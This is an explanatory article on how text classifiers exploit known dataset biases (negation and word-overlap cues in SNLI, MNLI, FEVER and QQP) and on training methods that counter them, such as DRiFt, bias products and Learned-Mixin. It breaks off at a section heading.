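# Training text classifiers to avoid known dataset biases: bias-only ensembles and causal contrastive learning

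## What dataset biases are and how they are tested

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing: spam or not spam, true or false, same meaning or different meaning. Developers train it on labelled examples and usually test it on other examples from the same collection. If a surface feature correlates with the label throughout that collection, a classifier can score well by using that feature alone, and the test will not reveal this. Researchers call such a feature a dataset bias, a shortcut or a spurious correlation if it does not reliably predict the label elsewhere.

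*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives an example. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A classifier might correctly output "yes" for this pair because it has identified who paid whom, or merely because every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. If the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the words are the same but the implication fails, and a classifier that relies on shared words still outputs "yes", incorrectly.

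Researchers have tried to remove this reliance during training in two main ways. One is to train a deliberately weak model on the known cue and use its predictions to change what the main model learns. The other is to contrast a text with versions in which a supposedly causal word has been changed. These versions are related to counterfactual examples, which are texts edited as little as possible so that their correct labels change. Most of this work uses three tasks whose biases are unusually well documented.

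### Three tasks and the origin of their cues

In natural language inference (NLI), the task in the example above, the classifier decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, written by about 2,500 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a photo caption, without the photo, and wrote three new captions, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. SNLI has 570,000 pairs, balanced across the three labels. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same method to build MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres ranging from government reports to telephone calls. Only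 five genres appear in the training data, so MNLI has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the other five.

Under this procedure, paid workers must repeatedly write a false sentence, and a quick way to do so is to negate the sentence on the screen. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) catalogued the resulting patterns. Words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" are especially common in contradictions. Entailed hypotheses tend to use general words, such as "animal" for a dog and "outdoors" for a beach, while neutral ones often add a cause or a purpose. Length is also a clue to the label, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral. SNLI's guidelines may have caused some of these patterns. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, they included "There are animals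 outdoors" as an example of a true alternative, and both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most closely tied to entailment.

A crude way to measure how well these habits predict the label is to hide the premise. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on hypotheses alone. It reached 61.8% on SNLI and 52.5% on MNLI, where always choosing the most common label would score 34.2% and 35.4%. Gururangan and colleagues had got 67.0% on SNLI with fastText, a far simpler classifier that uses only words and adjacent word pairs, so BERT's SNLI score understates how well the hypothesis alone can predict the label. The problem extends beyond these two datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites work by Poliak and colleagues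 in which hypothesis-only models beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten NLI datasets.

A low hypothesis-only score does not guarantee that a model given both sentences will benefit much from the premise either. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes a dataset whose writers tried to fool trained models. Hypothesis-only models do poorly on it, but in two of its three rounds RoBERTa, a retrained successor to BERT, did little better with the premise than without it.

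In fact verification, a classifier reads a claim and a piece of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) employed a trained team of 50 annotators to build the standard dataset, *FEVER*. The annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them in six prescribed ways, including negation, producing 185,445 claims in total. During trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without adding "not". To discourage this, the designers gave them more examples and made the interface highlight any alteration containing "not".

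Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that 83% of training claims containing "did not" are labelled "refutes", although refuted claims make up only about a fifth of the training set. BERT scored 61.7% from claims alone, against a baseline of 33.3%. To check whether BERT was drawing on facts it had seen in Wikipedia during pretraining, they trained a smaller claim-only classifier twice, with pretrained word vectors and with random ones. The scores were 57.3% and 54.1%, so world knowledge explains little of the effect. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) attributes the bias to the synthetic way annotators produced the claims. It also reports that RoBERTa scored 61.5% on claims alone and 88.9% with the evidence.

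Paraphrase identification asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains about 400,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site Quora. In an example from the Center for Data Innovation, "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and a longer rewording of it count as duplicates. The questions were not written for the dataset, so the word-overlap cue comes from how the pairs were chosen. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) points out that the non-duplicates are mostly related questions, few of which share many words. Only 20% of the roughly 1,000 pairs with exactly the same words are not paraphrases, so a classifier that ignores word order and always outputs "duplicate" is right on 80% of them.

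### Test sets in which the cue fails

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data in which the link between the cue and the label has been changed or removed, which is the kind of data needed to expose a shortcut.

HANS is the best-known test of this kind. McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, and half of the hypotheses do not follow. The templates cover three forms of the cue, each a special case of the one before:

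- Lexical overlap, where the premise contains all the hypothesis's words in any order. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence, where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent, where the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

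BERT trained on MNLI scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On the HANS pairs where overlap points to the right answer, it scored between 95% and 99%. On the pairs where overlap points to the wrong answer, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% on the three forms, with chance at 50%. These figures average about 55%, so a single overall HANS score can be misleading because it can combine near-perfect and near-zero results.

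HANS sentences are odd, but people can handle them. Mechanical Turk workers scored 76% and linguists 97%, and the workers did about equally well on both labels. McCoy and colleagues mostly attribute models' failures on HANS to the training set. Among MNLI training examples with full overlap, 2,158 are labeled entailment and 261 are not. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can fit them with a second shortcut based on negation. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%, which shows that the model already had the capacity to handle such sentences.

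Gururangan and colleagues built the "hard" subsets of SNLI and MNLI by running their hypothesis-only fastText classifier over the test sets and keeping the examples it got wrong. A likely example is an MNLI pair whose premise mentions 8 million in relief for emergency housing and whose hypothesis adds that the money "was still not enough to solve the problem". The label is neutral, but the word "not" suggests contradiction. DIIN, a strong neural model from before BERT, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set and 72.7% on its hard subset. On matched MNLI, it scored 77.0% and 64.1%.

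Different papers' "MNLI-hard" subsets do not always contain the same examples. MNLI's test labels are accessible only through an online evaluation system, so Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, built new hard sets from the development data. Hard examples may also still contain cues. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing the contradictions containing "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed examples. The word then predicts that an example is not a contradiction, so a model that had merely learned to reverse the old cue could do well.

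FEVER-Symmetric avoids this problem by balancing the labels exactly. Schuster and colleagues took 239 claim-evidence pairs and wrote a new pair with the same label for each. In one original pair, the claim is that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life, and the evidence refutes it by placing him in a Los Angeles street gang. In the new pair, the claim is that he moved from Cuba to California at 15, and the evidence refutes it by stating that he was born in Havana and never left. Swapping the evidence between the pairs reverses the labels, because the new evidence supports the old claim and the old evidence supports the new one. The old evidence is weak support in this example, since membership of a Los Angeles gang hardly shows that he moved at 15, but two people who checked 285 of the dataset's pairs agreed with its labels 94% of the time. Each claim occurs once with each label,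 so a classifier that sees only the claim can do no better than chance. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on the corresponding FEVER development data to 58.3% on FEVER-Symmetric. The set has 956 pairs, and *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) reports results on both this set and a second version.

Zhang and colleagues built PAWS to test paraphrase detection. A program swaps words within a real sentence, a language model filters out the clumsy results, and five people judge whether the two sentences in each pair mean the same thing. For example, a swap turns "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" To balance the labels in the Wikipedia part of the dataset, the researchers also translated sentences into German and back. BERT trained on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP but 33.5% on the 677 Quora pairs in PAWS set aside for evaluation. About 31% of the pairs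 in the Quora part are true paraphrases, so a program that always output "duplicate" would score about as well as BERT did.

More data helped here too. With about 12,000 PAWS pairs added to its training data, BERT reached 85.0% on PAWS with no loss on QQP. Adding such counterexamples is the obvious choice when they are available, but often they are not. For example, Schuster and colleagues judged a symmetric training set for FEVER too expensive to make. Changing the training procedure is an attempt to reduce reliance on bias without such examples.

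### A formal definition

He and colleagues describe the shift in terms of probabilities. Let $x$ be the input and $y$ its label, with $p$ for probabilities in the training data and $q$ for those in the test data. Suppose that $x$ consists of a biased part $b(x)$ and a stable part $g(x)$, which are independent of each other given the label. The training distribution then factors as

$$p(x,y) = p(g(x)\mid y)\;p(y\mid b(x))\;p(b(x)).$$

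The first factor stays the same at test time, and the last may too, since "not" can be just as common in the test sentences as in the training ones. The middle factor changes, so that $p(y\mid b(x)) \neq q(y\mid b(x))$ and "not" no longer predicts the label as it did in training.

Fitting the training data more closely therefore doesn't remove the bias. For a given input, the training probability of a label is proportional to $p(g(x)\mid y)\,p(y\mid b(x))$, so even a perfect learner relies on the cue. Suppose, for example, that 80% of training hypotheses with "not" are contradictions and 10% belong to each of the other labels. Suppose also that the stable part of one such example is four times as likely under entailment as under either alternative. The products are 0.8 for contradiction, 0.4 for entailment and 0.1 for neutral, so the perfect learner gives contradiction a probability of about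 62%. In test data where "not" carries no information about the label, the right answer would be entailment, with a probability of about 67%.

The independence assumption is doubtful for real sentences, because the same words can be both bias cues and part of the meaning. "Not" is a cue but also changes what a sentence means, and the words that produce high overlap are also needed to tell who paid whom. The definition describes the problem but gives no procedure for separating a sentence into $b(x)$ and $g(x)$.

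This is also why simply deleting the biased words doesn't work. Without "did not", the claim "Aristotle did not visit Athens" loses what the evidence has to confirm or refute. When the bias comes from word overlap between two sentences, there is no particular word to delete. He et al. write, "It is not the features that are biased but their relation with the label." Removing the easy examples also has a drawback, because some of them teach real facts about language, such as that a dog is an animal.

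### Known biases and bias-only models

Without test data from the shifted distribution, a learning algorithm cannot identify which features will stop working. A person has to supply that information, which is what makes a bias "known". The information can be quite vague. For example, a researcher may suspect that the bias is somewhere in the hypothesis without being able to name the words responsible.

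A bias-only model is a weak classifier that sees only the features suspected of carrying the bias, such as the hypothesis without its premise, the claim without its evidence, or a few measures of word overlap. If it predicts an example's label confidently and correctly, the example probably contains the shortcut. This is not certain, because the restricted input may miss part of the bias and may include legitimate information. The bias-only model's predictions alter what the main model learns during training, but the main model runs alone at test time.

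Knowledge of a bias often comes from the test sets. Utama and colleagues, for instance, chose the features for their bias-only models to match the bias that each out-of-distribution set targets. When the bias-only model is built around word overlap, a gain on HANS is evidence that the method can remove a bias that someone has already identified, but it is much weaker evidence of better language understanding in general.

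All these methods use softmax, cross-entropy and gradients, as ordinary training does. A classifier produces a score $u_j$ for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $e^{u_j}/\sum_k e^{u_k}$, that sum to one. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. The gradient gives the direction in which changing the model's parameters slightly would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Once the model has learned a shortcut that brings the loss on most examples close to zero, those examples contribute almost no gradient, and the examples that contradict the shortcut may be too rare to make the model stop using it.

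## Fitting what the bias-only model leaves unexplained

If a simple cue already predicts the label of a training example, a second model has little to gain from learning the same cue, provided that the first model's prediction counts towards the answer. He and colleagues built a training method on this idea and called it DRiFt, for "Debias by Residual Fitting". A residual is the part of the data that a first model fails to explain. In DRiFt, the bias-only model comes first and the main model fits what remains:

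1. Train the bias-only model on its restricted input, such as the hypothesis alone, with ordinary cross-entropy.
2. Freeze it, so that its parameters no longer change.
3. For each training example, add the bias-only model's score for every label to the main model's score for that label. Apply softmax to the sums, and update the main model to lower the cross-entropy of the result.
4. Discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone on test data.

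Freezing matters because, if both models trained on the sum together, nothing would stop the main model from learning the cue itself.

### Adding scores multiplies probabilities

Let $s_k$ be the bias-only model's score for label $k$ and $u_k$ the main model's score. Let $p_b$ and $p_m$ be the probabilities that the two models give separately. The combined probability is

$$p_c(k)=\frac{e^{s_k+u_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+u_j}}=\frac{p_b(k)\,p_m(k)}{\sum_j p_b(j)\,p_m(j)}.$$

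The second form follows because $e^{s_k+u_k}=e^{s_k}e^{u_k}$, and each model's softmax denominator cancels because it is the same for every label. Adding scores is therefore the same as multiplying probabilities and renormalising, which is called a product of experts. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, who proposed the same combination at about the same time, credit the technique to a 2002 paper by Geoffrey Hinton. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) uses log-probabilities in place of scores, which gives the same result because log-probabilities differ from scores only by a constant shared by all labels.

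For an example with correct label $y$, the loss splits into three terms:

$$-\log p_c(y)=-\log p_m(y)-\log p_b(y)+\log\sum_k p_b(k)\,p_m(k).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second doesn't depend on the main model, so it doesn't affect training. The third is new and is large when both models put their probability on the same labels. Minimising it pushes the main model away from the labels the bias-only model favours.

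To get the gradient, write the loss in terms of scores, as $-(s_y+u_y)+\log\sum_j e^{s_j+u_j}$, and differentiate with respect to $u_k$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_k}=p_c(k)-\mathbf{1}[k=y],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Ordinary training has the same formula with $p_m$ in place of $p_c$, so under DRiFt the main model learns from the combined classifier's error rather than its own. As the bias-only model's probability for the correct label approaches 1, so does $p_c(y)$. The gradient then vanishes and the main model learns nothing from the example. If the bias-only model is uniform, it multiplies every label's probability by the same number, so $p_c=p_m$ and training is ordinary.

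Most examples fall in between. Suppose the main model is untrained and gives each of the three labels a probability of one third, while the bias-only model responds to a "not" by giving 0.8 to contradiction and 0.1 to each of the others. The combined probabilities are then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the pair is a contradiction, the loss is 0.22, compared with 1.10 in ordinary training, and the size of the gradient on the contradiction score falls from 0.67 to 0.20. If the pair is an entailment, the loss is 2.30 and the size of the gradient on the entailment score is 0.90. The gradient on the contradiction score also grows, from 0.33 to 0.80, so the update lowers the contradiction score while raising the entailment score.

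Learning the cue a second time would make the combined predictions worse. If the main model also learned to output 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the combined probability of contradiction would be 97%. The loss would fall slightly when the cue is right, but rise from 2.30 to 4.19 when it is wrong. If the cue is right 80% of the time, the average loss would rise from 0.64 to 0.86.

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible main model, training ends when the combined probabilities match the true training probabilities. The main model's probabilities are then proportional to $p(y\mid x)/p_b(y)$. In the earlier example of a perfect learner misled by "not", the products were 0.8 for contradiction, 0.4 for entailment and 0.1 for neutral. Dividing them by the bias-only model's probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives 1, 4 and 1, so the main model gives entailment a probability of 67%, which is correct when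 "not" carries no information. The result is exact only because the example assumes the cue and the rest of the input are independent given the label. The division also removes any legitimate evidence the bias-only model has used, which hurt the performance of some main models.

### A planted cue

To test the method on a bias of known strength, He and colleagues added one to SNLI. They put a label name and the word "and" in front of every hypothesis. In training, the label was correct with a fixed probability, the "cheating rate", and random otherwise. In the test set it was always random. Their bias-only model was BERT trained on whole hypotheses, to imitate a researcher who suspects that the hypotheses contain a bias but doesn't know which words cause it.

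The three main models were BERT and two older, weaker ones, Decomposable Attention and ESIM. Decomposable Attention matches words between the two sentences and ignores their order. ESIM reads both sentences with recurrent networks, so it can use word order.

With ordinary training, all three models were robust to a mild bias, but their accuracy fell noticeably once the cheating rate passed 0.6. At a cheating rate of 0.9, accuracy was about 20 points lower than with no planted labels. With DRiFt, the largest drop was about 5 points.

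To explain the remaining drop, He and colleagues consider an ideal bias-only model that is certain and correct on every example with an informative planted label, and uniform on the rest. By the two limits above, using DRiFt with this model would be equivalent to deleting the examples with informative planted labels and training normally on the others. They ran that version, and it beat ordinary training throughout, but it still lost some accuracy at high cheating rates because few examples were left to learn from. DRiFt with the hypothesis-only model did worse than this ideal because hypotheses also contain legitimate evidence, which the main model then learned less well.

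Knowing exactly what the cue is would not be enough to reach this upper bound. At a cheating rate of 0.9, the planted label is right in about 93% of training examples, including the random ones that happen to match. A classifier that sees only the planted word can't tell the informative labels from the random ones, so it can't be certain on the former and uniform on the latter.

At a cheating rate of 1, every method fails. The bias-only model predicts every training example perfectly, so the gradient is zero and the main model stays at its random starting point. Ordinary training does no better on the test set, because the planted word predicts the training labels as well as the sentence's meaning does and is easier to learn. No training example has a planted word and a meaning that indicate different labels, and changing the loss can't add one. He and colleagues conclude that developers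 need more data or altered examples in this case.

Real datasets can come close to this. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, counted 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, out of about 393,000 training pairs. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261.) They then removed non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most overlap. With 6.4% removed, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, while removing the same number of random examples did not have this effect. These experiments used ordinary training, but DRiFt depends on the same rare examples and can give them more weight only if the dataset contains them.

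### Three guesses at the bias

For the real biases in SNLI and MNLI, He and colleagues compared three bias-only models:

- The hypothesis-only model is BERT without the premise.
- The bag-of-words model adds up the word vectors of each sentence, ignoring order, and feeds the two sums, their difference and their element-wise product to a small network. It scored 81.2% on SNLI and 66.1% on MNLI.
- The handcrafted model sees which hypothesis words also occur in the premise and which don't, the proportion of shared words, the difference in length, and whether "not" or "n't" appears. It scored 76.7% and 65.4%.

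He and colleagues report F1 on HANS, the main test. F1 combines the share of a model's "non-entailed" answers that are right with the share of non-entailed pairs that it finds. Half of the pairs in each part of HANS are entailed, so a model that always outputs one label gets an F1 of 66.7 for that label and 0 for the other. The handcrafted bias-only model always chose entailment and got exactly these scores, so it had captured the cue that HANS targets.

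The table gives their results for BERT trained on MNLI. The last three columns are F1 on non-entailed HANS pairs. "Deletion" means removing every training example that the bias-only model gets right.

| Training method and bias-only model | MNLI accuracy (%) | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| DRiFt, hypothesis-only | 84.3 | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
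| DRiFt, bag-of-words | 82.1 | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| DRiFt, handcrafted | 81.7 | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |
| Deletion, hypothesis-only | 65.5 | 46.0 | 36.6 | 72.2 |
| Deletion, bag-of-words | 54.9 | 66.4 | 64.2 | 65.3 |
| Deletion, handcrafted | 51.7 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 67.3 |

With the handcrafted model, DRiFt raised F1 on all three kinds of non-entailed pair but lowered performance on MNLI by 2.8 points. F1 on the entailed pairs also rose, from between 66.7 and 68.1 to between 71.2 and 77.4, so BERT had not simply switched to predicting non-entailment. Because the classes are balanced, accuracy on the non-entailed pairs can be calculated from the two F1 scores. It rose from roughly 4% to 62% on lexical overlap, from almost nothing to 27% on subsequence, and from 6% to 47% on constituent. Despite these large gains, BERT still misclassified most of the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs.

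He et al. say that the handcrafted model worked best because it was designed around word overlap. That explanation fits the subsequence and constituent results but not the lexical overlap result, where the hypothesis-only model did better (79.8 against 70.9) even though it has no access to the premise and so can't measure overlap. Some of the gain must come from something else, possibly longer training, since BERT had eight passes through the data under DRiFt and four under ordinary training.

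Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, found a similar pattern, with smaller gains on the two harder parts, when they trained BERT on MNLI in a product of experts with a shallow bias-only model. The bias-only model's inputs were yes-or-no features proposed by a language model and filtered by statistical tests. Over three seeds, average accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs rose from 9.5% to 54.3% for lexical overlap, from 1.4% to 15.3% for subsequence and from 5.3% to 29.0% for constituent. The lexical overlap gain is uncertain because the standard deviation across seeds was about 19 points. Accuracy on MNLI stayed within 1.2 points of ordinary training. RoBERTa had less room to improve, and its overall HANS score rose from 74.5% to 78.0%.

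In He and colleagues' experiments, DRiFt helped much less on a second group of tests, the "stress tests" that Naik and colleagues made from MNLI in 2018. Two of these append an irrelevant phrase, such as "false is not true", one to add a negation and the other to reduce the proportion of shared words. On entailed pairs in the negation test, BERT's F1 was 2.4 after ordinary training and 4.3 after DRiFt with the handcrafted model, which has a feature for negation. In the overlap test, F1 fell from 19.2 to 15.0. He and colleagues suggest that the appended phrases disturb models in ways other than through the cue, because the handcrafted bias-only model lost little accuracy on these tests, when it should lose a lot if its cues no longer predict the label. DRiFt did help with antonyms, where BERT's F1 rose from 66.0 to about 75 or 76 with each of the three bias-only models, although none of them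 targets antonyms.

### Deleting the biased examples

Deletion is the simpler remedy, and Gururangan and colleagues had already considered it. Its HANS scores in the table with the bag-of-words and handcrafted models are close to 66.7, so they are less impressive than they look. After deletion with the handcrafted model, BERT, which had nearly always predicted entailment, almost never did, and its F1 on the entailed pairs was 10.0, 4.7 and 9.1.

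Deleting the examples that a bias-only model gets right can reverse a cue. If developers remove every entailed pair with high overlap, the remaining high-overlap pairs are all non-entailed, and overlap becomes a strong sign of non-entailment. The SNLI results are consistent with this. After deletion with the bag-of-words model, ESIM scored 22.2%, well below the 34.2% from always choosing the most common label. A model that had merely learned too little would have scored about a third. DRiFt is less prone to this reversal because it keeps the examples that the bias-only model gets right, but with a smaller gradient.

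Deletion with the hypothesis-only model did less damage. Its F1 of 72.2 on the constituent pairs was the highest in the table, and it also did well on entailed constituent pairs. But it lowered BERT's MNLI score by 19 points.

More careful filtering can work much better. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) repeatedly trained simple classifiers on random parts of SNLI, using features from RoBERTa, and tested them on the rest. After each round they removed the examples that the classifiers had predicted most reliably, until 182,000 of 550,000 were left. A large RoBERTa trained on these scored 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5% on the three kinds of non-entailed HANS pair. It scored 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% when trained on the full dataset, and 56.6%, 19.6% and 13.8% when trained on a random 182,000 examples. On HANS, at least, the choice of examples made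 up for the loss of two thirds of the data. The filter needs no prior idea of what the bias is, so these results aren't directly comparable with DRiFt's.

A gentler option is to train on the full dataset, then concentrate on the hard examples. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) describes this approach, using examples that shallow models had trouble learning. BERT improved on HANS and lost only a little accuracy on MNLI.

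### Why weaker models lost more

DRiFt lowered scores far more for the two older models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, than for BERT. With the bag-of-words bias-only model, BERT lost 2.4 points on MNLI, ESIM lost 9.3 and Decomposable Attention lost 15.9. On SNLI they lost 6.1, 25.7 and 22.7 points, respectively. The older models also gained less on HANS. With the handcrafted bias-only model, F1 on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs rose only from 0.5 to 27.1 for Decomposable Attention and from 3.2 to 19.6 for ESIM.

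He and colleagues give two reasons. First, a bag-of-words model picks up real evidence along with the bias. It can learn, for instance, that "dog" in the premise and "animal" in the hypothesis suggest entailment. Its prediction already counts towards the answer during training, so learning the same relation would barely reduce the main model's loss. The bag-of-words model is then removed at test time. Second, Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so it is close to being a bag-of-words model itself. Most of what the bias-only model leaves unexplained depends on word order, which leaves little that Decomposable Attention can learn. BERT can represent word order, so it can still learn from what remains.

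The choice of bias-only model therefore matters. Using the hypothesis-only model, which overlaps least with what a full model needs, lowered Decomposable Attention's score on MNLI by only 3.6 points and ESIM's by 3.1.

Size alone probably doesn't explain BERT's advantage. Tu and colleagues trained a BERT of the same size from random weights, without pretraining. It scored 67.9% on MNLI and 49.9% on HANS, which is no better than chance. Their pretrained BERT scored 84.5% and 62.5%. They attribute the difference to pretrained models' ability to generalise from the few training examples that contradict a cue, which are the same examples that DRiFt emphasises.

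## Letting the model decide when to trust the bias

DRiFt adds the bias-only model's scores at full strength on every training example, even where the cue is unreliable. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, developed the same product of experts at about the same time and called it Bias Product. They derived it from Bayes' rule, which shows what assumption it depends on, and then built a dataset that violates that assumption. To fix this, they learn a number that scales the bias-only model's scores separately for each example.

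### The derivation

Let $x^b$ be the features that the bias-only model sees, and $x^{-b}$ a view of the same example that contains everything else. The goal is a main model that computes $p(y\mid x^{-b})$. Since developers usually can't produce $x^{-b}$, the derivation starts from $p(y\mid x)$, which ordinary training estimates, and finds the desired quantity inside it:

1. $p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x^b,x^{-b})$, because the two views together make up the whole example.
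2. $\propto p(y\mid x^{-b})\;p(x^b\mid y,x^{-b})$, by Bayes' rule with $x^{-b}$ held fixed.
3. $= p(y\mid x^{-b})\;p(x^b\mid y)$, **assuming that $x^b$ and $x^{-b}$ are independent given the label**.
4. $= p(y\mid x^{-b})\;\dfrac{p(y\mid x^b)\,p(x^b)}{p(y)}$, by Bayes' rule applied to the second factor.
5. $\propto p(y\mid x^{-b})\;\dfrac{p(y\mid x^b)}{p(y)}$, because $p(x^b)$ is the same for every label.

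The bias-only model provides $p(y\mid x^b)$. If the product of the two models has to match $p(y\mid x)$, the main model must provide the remaining factor.

Only the third line can be false. It assumes that within each class, such as contradiction, the rest of the text carries no information about whether "not" appears. This assumption would fail if "not" predicted contradiction well in telephone calls but badly in government reports, because the genre of the text would then indicate how much to rely on the cue.

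The last line also contains $p(y)$, the overall frequency of each label, which Clark and colleagues leave out in practice. Omitting it makes no difference in MNLI because the labels are equally frequent. With unequal frequencies, the main model would learn $p(y\mid x^{-b})/p(y)$ and overstate the rare labels. In their visual question answering experiments, Clark and colleagues wanted to remove the label frequencies anyway.

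### A cue that is reliable only some of the time

To test the assumption, Clark and colleagues added artificial tokens to MNLI hypotheses. In the data they call "Dependent", 80% of training hypotheses end with "0" and start with a token that indicates the correct label 90% of the time. The other 20% end with "1" and start with a random token. The final token shows whether the first token is informative, but does not itself favour any label. The bias-only model uses only the first token.

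On hypotheses ending in "1", where the first token is random, the product's main model gave the label named by that token an average probability of 22.5%. An unbiased model would give it 33%, so the main model had learned to treat the token as evidence against the label it names.

This happens because the bias-only model can only learn an average. Over the whole training set, the first token matches the right label about 79% of the time, so the bias-only model gives the label indicated by that token 79% and each of the others about 11%, whatever the final token is. If a pair ends in "1" and its sentences offer no other evidence, the combined probabilities should be one third each. To get that result, the main model must give the indicated label about 6% and the other two about 47% each, which cancels the bias-only model's contribution. Real sentences offer evidence, so the measured average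 is less extreme. The bias-only model is removed at test time, but the main model still compensates for it.

The same arithmetic gives the opposite error on pairs ending in "0". The named label is right for 90% of these pairs, but the bias-only model gives it a probability of only 79%, so the main model has to make up the difference. With no other evidence, the main model would give the named label a probability of about 55%. The product therefore over-corrects for the cue when it is random and under-corrects when it is usually right. Longer training would not remove these errors, because both come from fitting the training data well.

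Letting the bias-only model see the final token too would solve the problem, because it could then output the right probabilities in both situations. A researcher who planted both tokens can do this easily, but with a real dataset, they would need to know the cue and everything in the text that affects how reliable the cue is.

### The gate and the entropy penalty

Learned-Mixin, the method that Clark and colleagues propose, multiplies the bias-only model's log-probabilities by a gate $g(x)$ before adding them:

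$$p_c=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p_m+g(x)\log p_b\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_c(k)\propto p_m(k)\,p_b(k)^{g(x)}.$$

(This $g(x)$ is unrelated to the stable part of the input, which He and colleagues also write as $g(x)$.) A gate of 1 gives the ordinary product, and a gate of 0 gives ordinary training. If the bias-only model outputs probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a gate of 0.5 lowers the 0.8 to 0.59 and a gate of 2 raises it to 0.97.

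The gate is computed from the main model's last hidden layer $h(x)$, the vector from which the model makes its prediction:

$$g(x)=\mathrm{softplus}(w\cdot h(x))=\log\big(1+e^{w\cdot h(x)}\big).$$

Training adjusts the vector $w$ along with the rest of the main model. Softplus keeps the gate positive. A negative gate would reverse the cue's effect on the combined prediction. At $g=-1$, for instance, the combined probability would be proportional to $p_m/p_b$, and the main model would have to learn the cue more strongly than in ordinary training to compensate.

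On the Dependent data, the gate worked as intended. It averaged 0.00 where the first token was random and 1.91 where it was informative. On the pairs with a random token, the main model gave the label named by the token a probability of 34.5%, close to the unbiased 33%. A value above 1 makes sense for the informative pairs, because the bias-only model gives the named label a probability of only 79%, although the token is right 90% of the time. A gate of about 1.45 would correct for this, so the learned value was somewhat too high.

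The loss does not guarantee such a result. Whatever value the gate takes, a flexible enough main model can fit the training data equally well by learning probabilities proportional to $p(y\mid x)/p_b(y)^{g(x)}$. In one of these solutions, the gate is zero everywhere and the main model learns the whole bias. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that even ideal conditions no longer guarantee an unbiased main model when the gate is trainable.

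The collapse to zero does happen. In one of Clark and colleagues' question-answering experiments the average gate was 0.13, and the method did no better than ordinary training. They therefore added a penalty to the loss and called the result Learned-Mixin +H:

$$R=\lambda\,H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log p_b)\big),\qquad H(z)=-\sum_j z_j\log z_j.$$

$H$ is entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. In the example with 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.10 at a gate of 0, 0.64 at a gate of 1 and 0.16 at a gate of 2. The model therefore lowers the penalty by raising the gate. In the question-answering experiment, the average gate rose from 0.13 to 5.16.

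The penalty pushes the gate up on every example, so its weight $\lambda$ must be small enough for the gate to stay low where the cue is unreliable. Clark and colleagues used weights from 0.005 on synthetic data to 2.0 on question answering, and chose them based on results on the shifted test sets.

### Three planted cues

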